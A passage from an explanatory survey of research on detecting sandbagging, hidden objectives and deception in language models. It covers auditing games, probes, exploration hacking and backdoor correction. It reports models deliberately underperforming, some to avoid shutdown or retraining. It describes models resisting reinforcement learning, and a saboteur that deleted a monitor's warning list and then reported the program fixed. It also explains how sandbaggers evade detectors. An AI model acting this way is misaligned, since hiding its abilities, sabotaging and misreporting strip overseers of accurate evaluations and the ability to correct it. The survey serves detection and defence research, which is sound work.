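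Flipping a coin for each model would give 2.5 correct answers on average. It would do at least as badly as the blue team's first phase 19% of the time, so the result doesn't show that the methods were worse than guessing. The blue team may have exaggerated its probabilities, since it needed 90% to win. Its correct verdict on Oak was partly luck, because it gave a 92% probability that Oak was sandbagging on reasoning puzzles, where it wasn't, and 75% on the hacking exercises, where it was.

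The blue team had done better in a 40-hour trial game, where the benign models had no misleading habits. It cleared all three benign models and caught one of the two sandbaggers. The one it caught was trained on answers from a model told to make mistakes, and some of its errors looked deliberate, such as leaving the last row out of a table. The sandbagger it missed was trained on the real mistakes of weaker models.

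### Imitating a weaker model

When a model fails on purpose, the pattern of its answers can reveal that it is doing so. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), a small Llama model told to sandbag on a multiple-choice test picked option E or F 58% of the time. Even with only six options, an even spread would put a third of the answers there, which makes the total variation distance between the two patterns about 0.25. A tester could then tell them apart with about 40 answers, at an error rate of 5% each way.

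A sandbagger can copy a weaker model's mistakes instead of inventing its own. If the copy is perfect, the TV between the two models' answers is zero, and no number of questions will show which one the tester has. *AI Sandbagging*, an early paper on the subject, reported only "mediocre success" at this kind of imitation. The red team got further by training Cedar to match the 8B model's probabilities for each possible next word.

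| Task | 8B model | Cedar | Cedar with its password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning puzzles | 61% | 75% | 90% |
| Coding | 39% | 44% | 48% |
| Hacking exercises | 21% | 31% | 58% |
| Graduate-level science | 30% | 37% | 45% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 97% | 59% | 96% |

Cedar was still an imperfect copy of the 8B model. Going by the scores on reasoning puzzles, the total variation distance between the two models' answers to a randomly chosen puzzle was at least 0.14. About 120 puzzles would be enough to tell the models apart with a 5% chance of mistaking either one for the other.

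But the blue team had to distinguish Cedar from every benign model that might have given similar answers, which was harder than distinguishing it from the 8B model alone. A benign model that solves 75% of these puzzles would not be unusual. Cedar's poor tic-tac-toe was also weak evidence of sandbagging, even though the 8B model almost never lost, because Maple, a benign model, won or drew only 5% of its games.

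Yew presented the same problem in reverse. It had 300 extra layers that passed their input along unchanged, so it computed the same function as the 8B model, which the blue team knew to be benign. The blue team still gave Yew a 95% probability of sandbagging, partly because it kept repeating commands that had already failed. They expected a model with 73 billion parameters to do better. Their suspicion was reasonable based on the answers alone, because a strong model that imitated the 8B model perfectly would have given the same answers. Anyone who examined the weights of the extra layers could have found that these layers did nothing.

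### Reading transcripts and asking questions

The blue team relied mostly on black-box methods in the first phase. Its members read test transcripts and used AI agents to search for suspicious mistakes. One agent accused Baobab of sandbagging, partly because it interpreted the model's 49.9% accuracy on science questions as a sign of aiming for 50%. The searches found nothing suspicious in Cedar.

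The blue team also tried 16 different system prompts (standing instructions given to a model before a conversation). Some had nothing to do with the task, such as Bible verses. The team reasoned that irrelevant text shouldn't help a benign model but might disrupt a sandbagger's lock. But irrelevant text sometimes improved benign models too, and Cedar gained less from prompting than Yew or the 8B model did. The method's one success was a new prompt that raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by eight points.

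Asking a model whether it is sandbagging is no more reliable. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked a range of models 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. The ordinary Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct falsely confessed on three of them and the 8B model on six, though three other ordinary models never did. Asking about a password failed to detect the locks in Cedar or either sandbagger from the trial game.

Automated detectors trained on honest and deceptive text can also learn to recognize which model is writing instead of whether the text is deceptive. This happened in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, by Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues. Their classifiers caught 89% of deceptive answers when the honest and deceptive answers came from different models, but only 2% when they came from the same model.

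A more promising black-box method is to ask the same question in several ways. A model that lacks a skill tends to make the same mistakes each time, while one that is pretending has to choose where to fail each time, and its choices may not match. *Same Question, Different Lies* (Lin et al., 2026) reports that this comparison still gave a useful signal where other black-box methods failed. The method works on models told or trained to sandbag, and it needs no training data. However, a model that perfectly imitated a weaker one would reproduce its consistent mistakes too, so this method, like any other black-box test, would fail to detect it.

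### Probes and noise

The blue team trained probes to detect whether a model was playing an honest or a dishonest character. Across many tasks, these probes gave higher deception scores to Cedar than to the 8B model.

After the game, the researchers found that Cedar's scores fell when its prompt contained the password. The password doesn't change the weights, so the high scores can't be just a side effect of fine-tuning. In tic-tac-toe, the probes' deception scores tended to be higher in games that Cedar played correctly than in games where it blundered, which remains unexplained.

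The blue team didn't trust the probes enough to act on them. Double negatives triggered the probes in Baobab and Oak. Maple also seemed deceptive compared with a small set of ordinary conversations, but this false alarm disappeared when the researchers later used a larger and more varied set. Oak's probe did not work at all. Its score didn't rise even when the blue team told Oak to sandbag. In earlier work, *White Box Control at UK AISI* found that deception probes did consistently well on models simply told to sandbag.

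Probes for sandbagging can also measure something other than sandbagging. In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to separate a fine-tuned sandbagger from the original model. It then flagged at least 99% of the examples from two benign models with similar fine-tuning. Comparing the sandbagger with a benign fine-tuned model instead solved the problem within one training run, but this kind of probe met the researchers' standard on only one of five runs that it had not been trained on.

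Another white-box method adds random noise to the weights. Noise normally makes a model worse, but if it disrupts the sandbagging before it damages the skill, the model's score rises. Taylor and colleagues tried this after the game and took each model's best score at any noise level. That score averaged 1.09 times the normal score on tasks where the model was sandbagging and 1.04 times on tasks where it wasn't. The difference was statistically significant but too inconsistent to show whether any one model was sandbagging. Noise had typically doubled the scores of models that were only told to sandbag.

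### Restoring a hidden skill with one example

*Elicitation* means bringing out the best performance a model is capable of. In the second phase, the blue team picked a question that was difficult for a suspect model and repeatedly trained the model on a correct solution from a stronger one. They kept the version that improved most on the test. After training on a single demonstration from each test, Cedar performed better than it did with its password.

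Training a model on one solved science problem can't teach it the rest of science, so if its scores on other questions then rise sharply, most of the knowledge must already have been in its weights. Cedar's weights contained the 70-billion-parameter model's skills along with a learned tendency not to use them, and training only had to change that tendency.

Even one demonstrated solution is strong evidence against the weaker way of answering. Suppose the solution is 200 words long, and the strong model gives each word 1.1 times the probability that the weak model does. The strong model is then 1.1^200, or about 190 million, times as likely as the weak model to produce the whole solution. Gradient descent doesn't perform exactly this calculation, but it makes the demonstrated words more probable, and the easiest way to do that may be to stop imitating the weak model.

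The blue team ran out of time before it could train any model on the hacking exercises or train Yew at all. When the researchers later trained Oak on one solved hacking exercise, its score rose by 35 points. They think this result would have been enough to identify Oak as a sandbagger, and that training Yew would probably have shown that it was not sandbagging. The blue team might then have classified four of the five models correctly, although it is easier to choose the right experiment once you know the answers.

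A large gain is still unreliable evidence of sandbagging, because benign models can underperform too. Training on one example raised Baobab's science score by 10 points, and the blue team kept accusing it. The 8B model gained 10 points on some of the reasoning puzzles. Most models became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe, where the opponent always responds the same way, so a model can win by repeating the moves it was shown. Choosing the best of several trained versions also inflates the gains a little, since some will score well by chance. The gain can be misleading even for a real sandbagger, as with Oak, which gained 35 points from training but only 13 from its password.

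If a tester wants to know how dangerous a model is, it hardly matters why training raised the model's score. Even if a benign model gains 10 points, the higher score is the better estimate of what it can do. Removing sandbagging therefore requires only that every model perform at its best, while detecting it requires knowing how much a benign model would have gained. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* argues that detection is still worth pursuing, because a model that sandbags may also be deceptive in other ways.

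The demonstration also has to match the task. Training Cedar on one science solution raised its score on the hacking exercises by 17 points and its tic-tac-toe score by 41. Oak sandbagged only on the hacking exercises, and training it on a solved reasoning puzzle did not raise its score on them. Training models not to refuse requests, which had worked in earlier studies, did not improve either model's performance.

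The training demonstrations may also have to match the conditions in which the model sandbags. Soopal and colleagues built a model that failed math problems when a label in its prompt said that it was being audited. After training on 50 correct solutions without the label, the model's accuracy with the label went from 4% to 1%. In a separate test on a smaller model, adding the label to the demonstrations raised accuracy from 4% to 24%, though on only 25 questions. Cedar was easier to unlock in this respect because it sandbagged by default, so ordinary demonstrations already matched the conditions in which it failed.

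### If a model resists training

The red team trained Cedar and Oak to fail in certain conditions, so the models didn't have to work out for themselves when or why to fail. This probably made them harder to catch than a model that has to plan its sandbagging in writing, which a tester might read. It may also have made them easier to unlock, because they had no reason to resist. All the tests had clear answers, unlike open-ended research, where people may not be able to write a perfect demonstration. The results come from one blue team and ten models, including those in the trial game, which is too few to give reliable detection rates.

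When nobody can write demonstrations, developers can use *reinforcement learning*, in which a model makes its own attempts and training strengthens those that score well. A model could resist by never making a good attempt. Suppose training compares eight attempts at each problem. If the model succeeds half the time, at least one of the eight succeeds in 99.6% of cases. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, that figure falls to 0.08%, and training usually has nothing to strengthen.

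In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models with 14 billion parameters to behave this way. One model normally passed about 65% of its coding tests, but only about 20% when the task showed signs of a safety evaluation. Reinforcement learning barely improved the lower score. During training that rewarded correct answers, a similar model got worse at biology questions marked as an evaluation and better at similar unmarked ones.

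Demonstrations still worked, because the model didn't have to produce the good answers itself. About 100 training steps on correct code from a smaller model fully restored the coding skill. Ten steps raised the biology model's accuracy from 80% to 98%. Other AI models could pick out the sandbaggers from their answers alone, and adding noise to the sandbaggers' weights temporarily raised their scores. Jang and colleagues caution that their models reasoned openly about underperforming and that stealthier ones might be harder to catch.

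If models can resist reinforcement learning, a model's failure to improve is much weaker evidence that it lacks a skill. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is hiding a dangerous skill, and that training would reveal such a skill 95% of the time. If the model's score doesn't rise, that chance falls to about 0.6%. If half of the models with a hidden skill could resist the training completely, the chance would fall only to about 5.5%.

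A model might also resist training on demonstrations by performing well whenever it recognizes that it is being trained and continuing to sandbag otherwise. Experiments on Cedar and Oak could not test this, because neither model had a goal to protect.

### Sandbagging in frontier models

Jang and colleagues also checked whether leading models would underperform without being trained to. They told the models that they were in training and that showing a dangerous ability would lead to shutdown or retraining. When the prompt also encouraged strategic thinking and gave the models a way to underperform, accuracy fell by up to about 58 points for Gemini 3.0 Pro and 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When given minimal information, most models answered honestly, refused, or gave wrong answers to avoid spreading dangerous knowledge.

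Models were somewhat more likely to hold back when they found the information themselves in files. Across 12 models, an AI judge found deliberate underperformance aimed at influencing training in 17.9% of trials with the least information and 23.3% with the most. Jang and colleagues conclude that current models don't do this spontaneously. The 17.9% rate is consistent with this conclusion because even the shortest files described the training, but it suggests that models may need little prompting.

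Persuasive enough threats can make older models sandbag too. In *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness*, Chaudhary (2026) gave models documents warning that high scores would make them lose their abilities. A simple warning had almost no effect on GPT-4o-mini's arithmetic, but its accuracy fell from 97.8% to 4% after another AI repeatedly revised the warning to make it more persuasive. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 8.3%. The drop was smaller on general science and math questions, where GPT-4o-mini often wrote that it would answer wrongly but then gave the right answer.

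These models may have been trying to protect their abilities, or they may have treated the documents as instructions to fail. Chaudhary argues against the second explanation because replacing a model's reasoning with reasoning from a normal session restored the correct answer in 99.3% of cases. But the replacement reasoning usually led to the right answer, so it could have restored that answer whatever caused the mistake. The experiment gives better evidence that a tester could have caught the sandbagging without access to the weights, because in nearly all of the 2,419 wrong answers examined, the model's written reasoning showed that it was holding back.

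## Audits for hidden objectives, with and without access to internals

In the sandbagging game, the testers knew what kind of deception to look for. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set a more open task in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Four teams had to identify a model's hidden objective without knowing beforehand what was wrong with the model.

The model's planted objective was to get high scores by exploiting the known biases of a *reward model*, a program that grades a language model's answers during training. If the grader favored long answers, for example, the model would pad its answers whether or not this helped the user. To build an open copy of the model, Anthropic first trained Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic documents describing 52 of these biases. According to United Nations University, the original model kept pursuing its objective even after it was trained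 not to admit to any such tendency.

Three of the four teams found the objective. Their methods included examining the model's internal features, attacking it with unusual prompts and searching its training data. The successful teams had the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only query the model.

The result favors access, but four teams are too few to show how much it helps. If access made no difference and one team failed, there would be a one in four chance that it was the team without access. The teams with access had both the weights and the training data, so the comparison can't show which mattered. The data may have been unusually revealing, because it described the biases in plain words. A model that acquired an objective without anyone planting it might have no such documents in its training data.

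The black-box team's problem was to think of the right explanation among a vast number of possible ones. Its failure doesn't illustrate the theorems about indistinguishable models, because this model exploited the biases in its answers, and its outputs therefore differed from those of a well-intentioned model.

Outside investigators may get even less access than the team that failed. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on the only external investigation. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the researchers had to keep to seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved.

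Goyal, Cen and Ho also built an audit that fails with only black-box access. A dishonest developer answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input, and the auditor trains a detector to catch this. The detector's AUROC is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen manipulated response above a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. When the auditor saw only the model's yes-or-no answers, the AUROC stayed at about 0.5 regardless of the number of queries or the size of the detector. Adding the model's raw score raised it by 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer added 0.06, and the first added 0.05. The models were small classifiers with five input values, so the sizes of these gains may not carry over to language models.

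### Automated auditors

Human audits are slow, and testers who already know the answer can't repeat one. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI investigator built on Claude Haiku 4.5 to audit 56 models. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The researchers trained each behavior into four models, using either example conversations or documents describing the behavior, and then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess.

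The investigator audited every model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses matched the hidden behavior.

| Tools | Uses internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | No | 35.5% |
| Chat and three special prompting methods, each tried separately | No | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat and raw text completion, with a helper model | No | 58.0% |
| Chat and writing the user's messages, with a helper model | No | 53.2% |
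| Chat and prefilled answers, with a helper model | No | 51.6% |
| Chat and "honesty steering" | Yes | 22.3% |

The investigator had the same three special methods with and without a helper model. In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. In the second method, the model writes the user's next message, and in the third, the investigator supplies the opening words of the model's answer. These methods helped little when the investigator had to operate them itself, and in two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the investigator never used it. The methods worked much better when the helper wrote many varied prompts and returned all the results at once.

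No white-box tool did as well overall as these organized black-box methods. On the easiest group of models, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the more effective training against confession, they lowered it by three or four points. Honesty steering, which changes a model's activations to make it more honest, was harmful because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator pursued the false leads.

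Part of the reason may be that most of the white-box tools examined activations from 50 generic prompts. One model flattered only Anthropic researchers, so it may have shown nothing unusual on those prompts, and no white-box tool helped expose it. When the helper made this model write user messages, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic, because its training data was full of them. The investigator then compared how the model treated different users and found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

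Internals were more useful for a model that was skeptical of AI regulation. With chat alone, the investigator identified this behavior in one of 16 runs. It succeeded in eight when it could also use a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks activations into features people can interpret. Features related to regulation led it to ask about AI policy. But two of the black-box methods with a helper succeeded in 15 runs each.

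AuditBench therefore doesn't support a general claim that white-box tools beat good questioning. It doesn't contradict the result with the human teams either, since the investigator never had the training data and often made poor use of what the tools found. For a model that hard-coded the answers to programming tests, the autoencoder pointed to competitive programming, but the investigator still asked generic coding questions.

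The black-box results may also overstate how well these methods work in general. Text completion succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents, but those models could often reproduce descriptions of their own behavior. On the hardest group, which was trained on example conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. All 56 models had a hidden behavior, so the benchmark can't measure how often the investigator would wrongly flag a model without one.

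Two other studies suggest that results depend heavily on the models being audited. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI auditor looked for biases planted in medical models, and black-box methods worked for some biases but not others. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) used training access to audit smaller AuditBench models. In an initial check, only seven of 13 models clearly showed their documented behavior. The method worked on all seven, but with so few models, its true success rate could be as low as 65%, at 95% confidence.

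In an earlier test described in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that held hundreds of conversations in parallel found seven of ten planted behaviors. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) also included clean models. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two benign versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and a human auditor had two hours to judge the models.

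The auditor classified all five correctly, with more than 97% confidence for each saboteur. In one transcript, an engineer asked a saboteur to repair a crashing program that monitored AI systems for deception. The saboteur deleted the list of warning signs and reported the program fixed. The automated agent's own summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had flagged individual acts of sabotage by the other two, but the averages obscured this evidence because even the benign versions often behaved erratically.

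This was an easy test in one important respect, since nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide.

### How a probe for deception works

An auditor with white-box access can also train a probe to recognize deception directly. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, did this with pairs of truthful and deceptive answers to the same prompt. They recorded the activations at the middle layer of the model at the end of each answer. If h is this list of numbers, the probe's score is

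1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b so that deceptive answers score close to 1 and truthful ones close to 0. The researchers then choose a threshold that catches a given share of the lies, such as 90%, and count the truthful answers it wrongly flags. They have to use examples left out of training, because the probe might have memorized the training examples. On held-out examples, the probes had AUROCs above 0.98 in every model tested, from 0.6 billion to 405 billion parameters.

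Most of a probe's alarms can be false even when its AUROC is high. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for detecting when AI agents falsify work had an AUROC of 0.979. At a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the sessions that contained falsified work.

Suppose a company screens 100,000 sessions with these rates, and agents falsify their work in 100 of them.

| | Falsified sessions flagged | Honest sessions flagged | Alarms that are real |
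|---|---|---|---|
| 2% false-positive rate | 57 | 1,998 | 2.8% |
| 1% false-positive rate | 19 | 999 | 1.9% |

The stricter threshold lowers the share of alarms that are real, because it halves the false alarms but loses two-thirds of the true ones. The table also understates false alarms, because the 2% rate was for single turns. An honest session of ten turns would have about an 18% chance of at least one false alarm if the turns were independent. For half the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, no more than about 0.06% of honest sessions could set one off. A tester would need over 5,000 honest sessions without a false alarm to establish such a rate with 95% confidence.

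The probe can still be useful as a first filter. In the first row, reviewers would read about 2,000 sessions instead of 100,000 and find more than half of the falsified ones.

This probe also shows that reading activations is different from reading the intentions of the model that wrote the text. Google's Gemini produced the sessions, but the probe read the activations of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the transcripts. The probe could therefore use only information in the transcripts. If an honest and a deceptive version of Gemini had produced identical transcripts, the probe would have given them identical scores.

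### When the lies are unfamiliar

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) that probes could predict when backdoored models were about to misbehave, with AUROCs above 0.99. Probe results on other kinds of lies are much more uneven.

Goyal and colleagues trained probes to detect lies in four language models, which were instructed either to answer truthfully or to deceive. With all the available data and access, the probes' AUROC averaged 0.99 on new examples of this kind of lie but only 0.67 on other kinds. In one of the harder cases, models chose wrong answers to dangerous questions without being told to lie, and the probes for two models did no better than guessing. More training data often made performance on new kinds of lie slightly worse. The probes may partly have learned to recognize the effects of an instruction to deceive,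 and a model with its own reasons for lying wouldn't need such an instruction.

Access to internals did help detect familiar lies. Probes with access to one hidden layer reached 0.92 with 100 labeled transcripts, while probes without access to any hidden layers reached 0.90 with 3,000. Access to more hidden layers added little.

A model's activations may contain the information needed to detect an unfamiliar lie even when a probe fails to use it. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested seven types of probe on four kinds of lie told by a Mistral model, including false denials of knowing how to do something dangerous. An ordinary probe trained on other lies had an AUROC of about 0.14 on these denials, so it usually gave honest answers higher deception scores than the lies. A probe trained on labeled examples of the denials reached about 0.95, although it read the model's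 activations after a follow-up question.

Reversing the ordinary probe's scores would turn 0.14 into 0.86, but a tester would need labeled examples to know to reverse them. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) similarly found that matching probes to particular kinds of deception could improve the AUROC by 0.108, compared with 0.032 for one universal probe. They recommend choosing probes for specific threats, which is harder if the tester doesn't know how a model might be deceiving them.

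Probes can also raise many false alarms on unfamiliar data. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on one collection of lies and applied them to another. At a threshold meant to catch 90% of lies, the probes for Qwen models flagged over 30% of truthful answers.

Training can make a probe less reliable by rewarding the lies it misses. Hollinsworth and colleagues simulated training in which an expert reviews only the answers that a probe flags, and a cheaper reviewer handles the rest. The cheaper reviewer prefers an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time, while the expert prefers a detected lie to the truth 12% of the time. After training on these preferences with a probe set to catch 99% of lies, 34% of the smallest Llama model's answers were undetected lies, compared with 14% of the largest model's. These percentages use a different probe threshold from the one in training, and some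 of the deception was already present before the last stage of training.

In one such lie, a model had information that an activist's personal data had leaked to the company she was protesting against. When she asked how her preparations were going, it replied with warnings about police patrols and counterprotesters but left out the leak. The probe scored this answer 0.0009 for deception, lower than the 0.0043 it gave an answer that disclosed the leak.

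*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2025), from FAR.AI, argues that ordinary training is less likely to defeat probes than to defeat black-box monitors. Training acts mostly on a model's outputs, and changing the internal features a probe uses may also damage the model's abilities. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite evidence that models can learn to evade a probe when training directly rewards them for lowering its score, but also that limiting how far training can change the model can prevent this.

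### From labeled lies to hidden intentions

A more basic difficulty is that researchers can validate a probe only on behavior that someone has labeled. The deception that matters most is the kind nobody has recognized, so using the probe to detect it means extrapolating beyond the labeled examples. Adding more examples of recognized deception makes the probe's measured accuracy more precise, but doesn't test whether the probe works on the unrecognized kind.

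In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers who want to detect strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something, lack examples they can confidently label. A dog may whine at the door because it has learned that whining leads to playtime in the garden, without any idea of what its owner believes. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may likewise have learned only a reflex. The same may be true of backdoored models, so a probe that works on them may fail on a model that plans its deception.

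Role-play also makes probe results ambiguous. In one benchmark, a model plays a secret service agent who must decide whether to tell the president about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described its rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story. When asked who would write prompts like those in the benchmark, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. If a probe doesn't flag such an answer, it may have missed a lie, or it may be correct because the answer is fiction.

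Instructions can also change what a model believes. When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, it kept up this identity under questioning that easily made it drop other roles. Smith and colleagues think it may have believed the prompt, in which case its false claim to be Qwen was honest.

Using a model's written reasoning to label its lies avoids some of this uncertainty, but any deception the model doesn't write down is then mislabeled as honest. Researchers could end up with a probe that detects only deception planned in writing, and have no way to notice that it misses the rest.

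FAR.AI's essay gives a reason to expect probes to generalize anyway. A model probably has to represent both the truth and the fact that it is hiding it in order to keep its story consistent and deceive only when it won't be caught. Smith and colleagues accept that such a shared mechanism may exist but argue that it doesn't have to. For example, a chess program can regularly use a certain kind of attack without any internal feature that represents the attack, because its search keeps finding good moves of that kind. Deception could arise from a model's planning in the same way. They claim only that nobody can yet test whether probes work on strategic deception, not that probes will fail.

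Testers can avoid much of this problem if they use internals only to find inputs on which a model will misbehave. In the case of the model opposed to AI regulation, the autoencoder gave testers a topic to ask about, and the model's answers supplied the evidence, so the autoencoder didn't have to be validated as a detector of political bias. Wrong leads waste time, and as honesty steering showed, enough of them can make an audit less successful. But they need not lead to a false accusation if the tester insists on seeing the misbehavior.

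This approach works only if the tester can produce the conditions that trigger misbehavior. That may be impossible if the model has a cryptographic backdoor or misbehaves only in circumstances no test can imitate. The tester could then find suspicious internals but be unable to demonstrate any misbehavior.

### Whether the evidence has to be behavioral

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks that internal evidence alone will rarely be enough to persuade people. In *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* (2025), he argues that a finding of serious misalignment matters mainly if it leads to a strong response, such as withdrawing a model. The people who would have to agree to that response may be skeptical, and many won't be experts. They can read a transcript in which a model sabotages a safety monitor, but they can't check a claim that the model's activations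 resemble those of a model that is lying. Even experts may have little reason to trust a method with no record of success on real cases. Greenblatt still thinks internals can help find behavioral evidence.

Smith and colleagues support part of this argument, writing that developers need evidence that a detector works before they take costly steps based on its results, especially when they lack clear behavioral evidence.

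One objection is that a model skilled at deception may never produce the behavioral evidence. FAR.AI's hidden-goal model slips the word "incidentally" into its answers about physics. When questioned aggressively, it kept denying that it had a hidden goal, and it confessed only when given a password. Anyone who looked for its odd habit could see it, but a model waiting for an opportunity after release might show no sign of its goal. Such a model would be no safer if Greenblatt is right, and developers could have good reason to suspect it but still be unable to persuade anyone to act.

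Behavior can also be ambiguous. The transcripts of Anthropic's models breaking into real systems clearly showed what the models did, but researchers still disagreed about what the models believed. A skeptical board would have the same doubts about a damning transcript that affect the labels for probes, namely whether the behavior was a reflex or role-play. Such a transcript can still show that a model is dangerous to use, which may be enough for a decision about release, even if it doesn't show why the model acted as it did.

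The standard of proof should also depend on how drastic the response is. In the screening example, an alarm raises the probability of falsified work from 0.1% to 2.8%, which is enough to justify having someone read the session but far too little to justify withdrawing the model. A developer could also record a probe's alarms before anyone investigates them, then publish how many led investigators to misbehavior that others could see. A good record would make later alarms more persuasive, but it would cover only deception that someone had exposed, so skeptics could still ask how the probe performs on deception that no one has exposed.

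## Getting reliable answers without establishing intentions

A developer who can't establish what a model wants may still be able to rely on its answers. For some tasks, a user can choose the questions, or demand supporting evidence, so that the model either gives the right answer or gets caught, whatever its goal. How well this works depends on the structure of the task.

### Correcting a rigged calculator

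Vafa (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, gives the example of a calculator with occasional bugs. A user wants to add 595 and 1,431 but worries that the calculator gets this sum wrong. The user picks a random number r, asks for 595 + r and 1,431 − r, and then asks for the sum of the two results. If r is 300, the last question is 895 + 1,131, and the answer is 2,026. Because r cancels out, every choice of r should give the same total. The user repeats this with many values of r and accepts the most common total.

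If errors occur at random in 15% of calculations, all three calculations in a round will be right about 61% of the time. After 201 rounds, the chance that most of the totals are wrong is less than 1 in 1,000.

A rigged calculator could defeat this method by failing on every sum that includes 595. To prevent that, each question has to look completely random on its own. In arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock, the user could ask for (595 + r) + (1,431 + s) and for r + s, with r and s random, and subtract the second answer from the first. The user would have to do some additions without the calculator, which is pointless when the task is addition but worthwhile for harder functions.

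Alam and Saalmann (2026), in *Lecture 17*, notes from an MIT course, explain how to get reliable answers from a model that computes polynomials, functions built from addition and multiplication. Suppose a model multiplies pairs of numbers in arithmetic that wraps around at 101, and an attacker has made it give wrong answers for 1% of pairs, including 3 × 5.

The user picks a random direction, say (10, 20), and takes three steps in that direction from the point (3, 5), without ever asking for 3 × 5.

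| Steps from (3, 5) | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 × 25 | 22 |
| 2 | 23 × 45 | 25 |
| 3 | 33 × 65 | 24 |

Along any straight line, the product is a quadratic function, so three points determine it. Extending it back to the starting point gives 3 × 22 − 3 × 25 + 24 = 15, which is the right answer.

Each of the three questions, taken alone, is equally likely to be any pair of numbers, so each has a 1% chance of getting a wrong answer. One line therefore gives a wrong result at most 3% of the time. With 11 random lines, the chance that most of them give wrong results is less than one in three million. For a polynomial of degree d, each line takes d + 1 questions and gives the right result at least two-thirds of the time if the model is wrong on no more than 1/(3(d + 1)) of all inputs.

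This guarantee covers every input, including the one the attacker cares about most. To corrupt the answer for one chosen input, the attacker would have to corrupt so many others that an ordinary accuracy test would expose the model. The user should ask each question in a fresh session, because a model given two points on the line could compute where the line started.

### Removing backdoors without finding them

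In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) apply the same idea to backdoors, including those that cryptography makes undetectable. They compare this approach to washing hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The defender needs only black-box access to the suspect model and, for some versions, trusted examples. Whatever accurate model the attacker supplies, the corrected answers must be essentially the same as those of a clean model the attacker had no part in choosing. Indistinguishability helps the defender here, because the attacker can't do harm through choices that barely affect the final answers.

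The theorems have two requirements. The suspect model must be accurate on average, which the defender can check on a modest number of trusted examples. The right answers must also follow a suitable pattern, and the defender usually has to take this on trust. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that correction is possible for three patterns:

- If the right answers are close to a linear function of n numbers, the defender can correct the answer to any single input. The number of questions doesn't grow with n, whereas learning the function from scratch would take at least on the order of n examples.
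- If the right answers are close to a polynomial, a similar method works, but errors grow much faster as the degree rises.
- If the right answers are close to a weighted sum of parity functions, none with a very small weight, the defender can build an entire clean model. Shallow decision trees are one example.

For parity functions, the defender uses the suspect model only to learn which parities matter, then estimates their weights from trusted examples. The attacker can't hide an important parity without making the suspect model inaccurate. The total variation distance between the defender's resulting model and a clean one is negligible.

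The conditions for the linear case are hard to meet in practice. Suppose a bank uses a model to set interest rates from 20 numbers about each applicant, and the correct rate is nearly a linear function of those numbers. To guarantee that every corrected rate is within one percentage point of the correct one, the basic theorem requires the model to be within 0.0025 points on almost all applications. Most of the volume of a 20-dimensional region lies near its edge, so random points on a line through an applicant tend to be far from the applicant and close to one another. Extending a line from two points that are close together to a distant one magnifies any error in the model's rates at those two points. The theorem also assumes that applications are spread evenly over a region without dents or holes, and real applications are not.

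In exchange, the attacker may choose the input, whereas the Alignment Research Center's game required a random trigger. The corrected model can still make mistakes, but the attacker can't choose which inputs they occur on, apart from small errors within the permitted margin.

### Averaging over nearby inputs

*Randomized smoothing*, the defense that averages a model's answers over slightly altered copies of an input, makes a weaker assumption about the task. If the alterations are random noise with standard deviation σ, and the most common answer wins with a share p, then no change to the input smaller than

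R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed answer. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normally distributed quantity falls with probability p.

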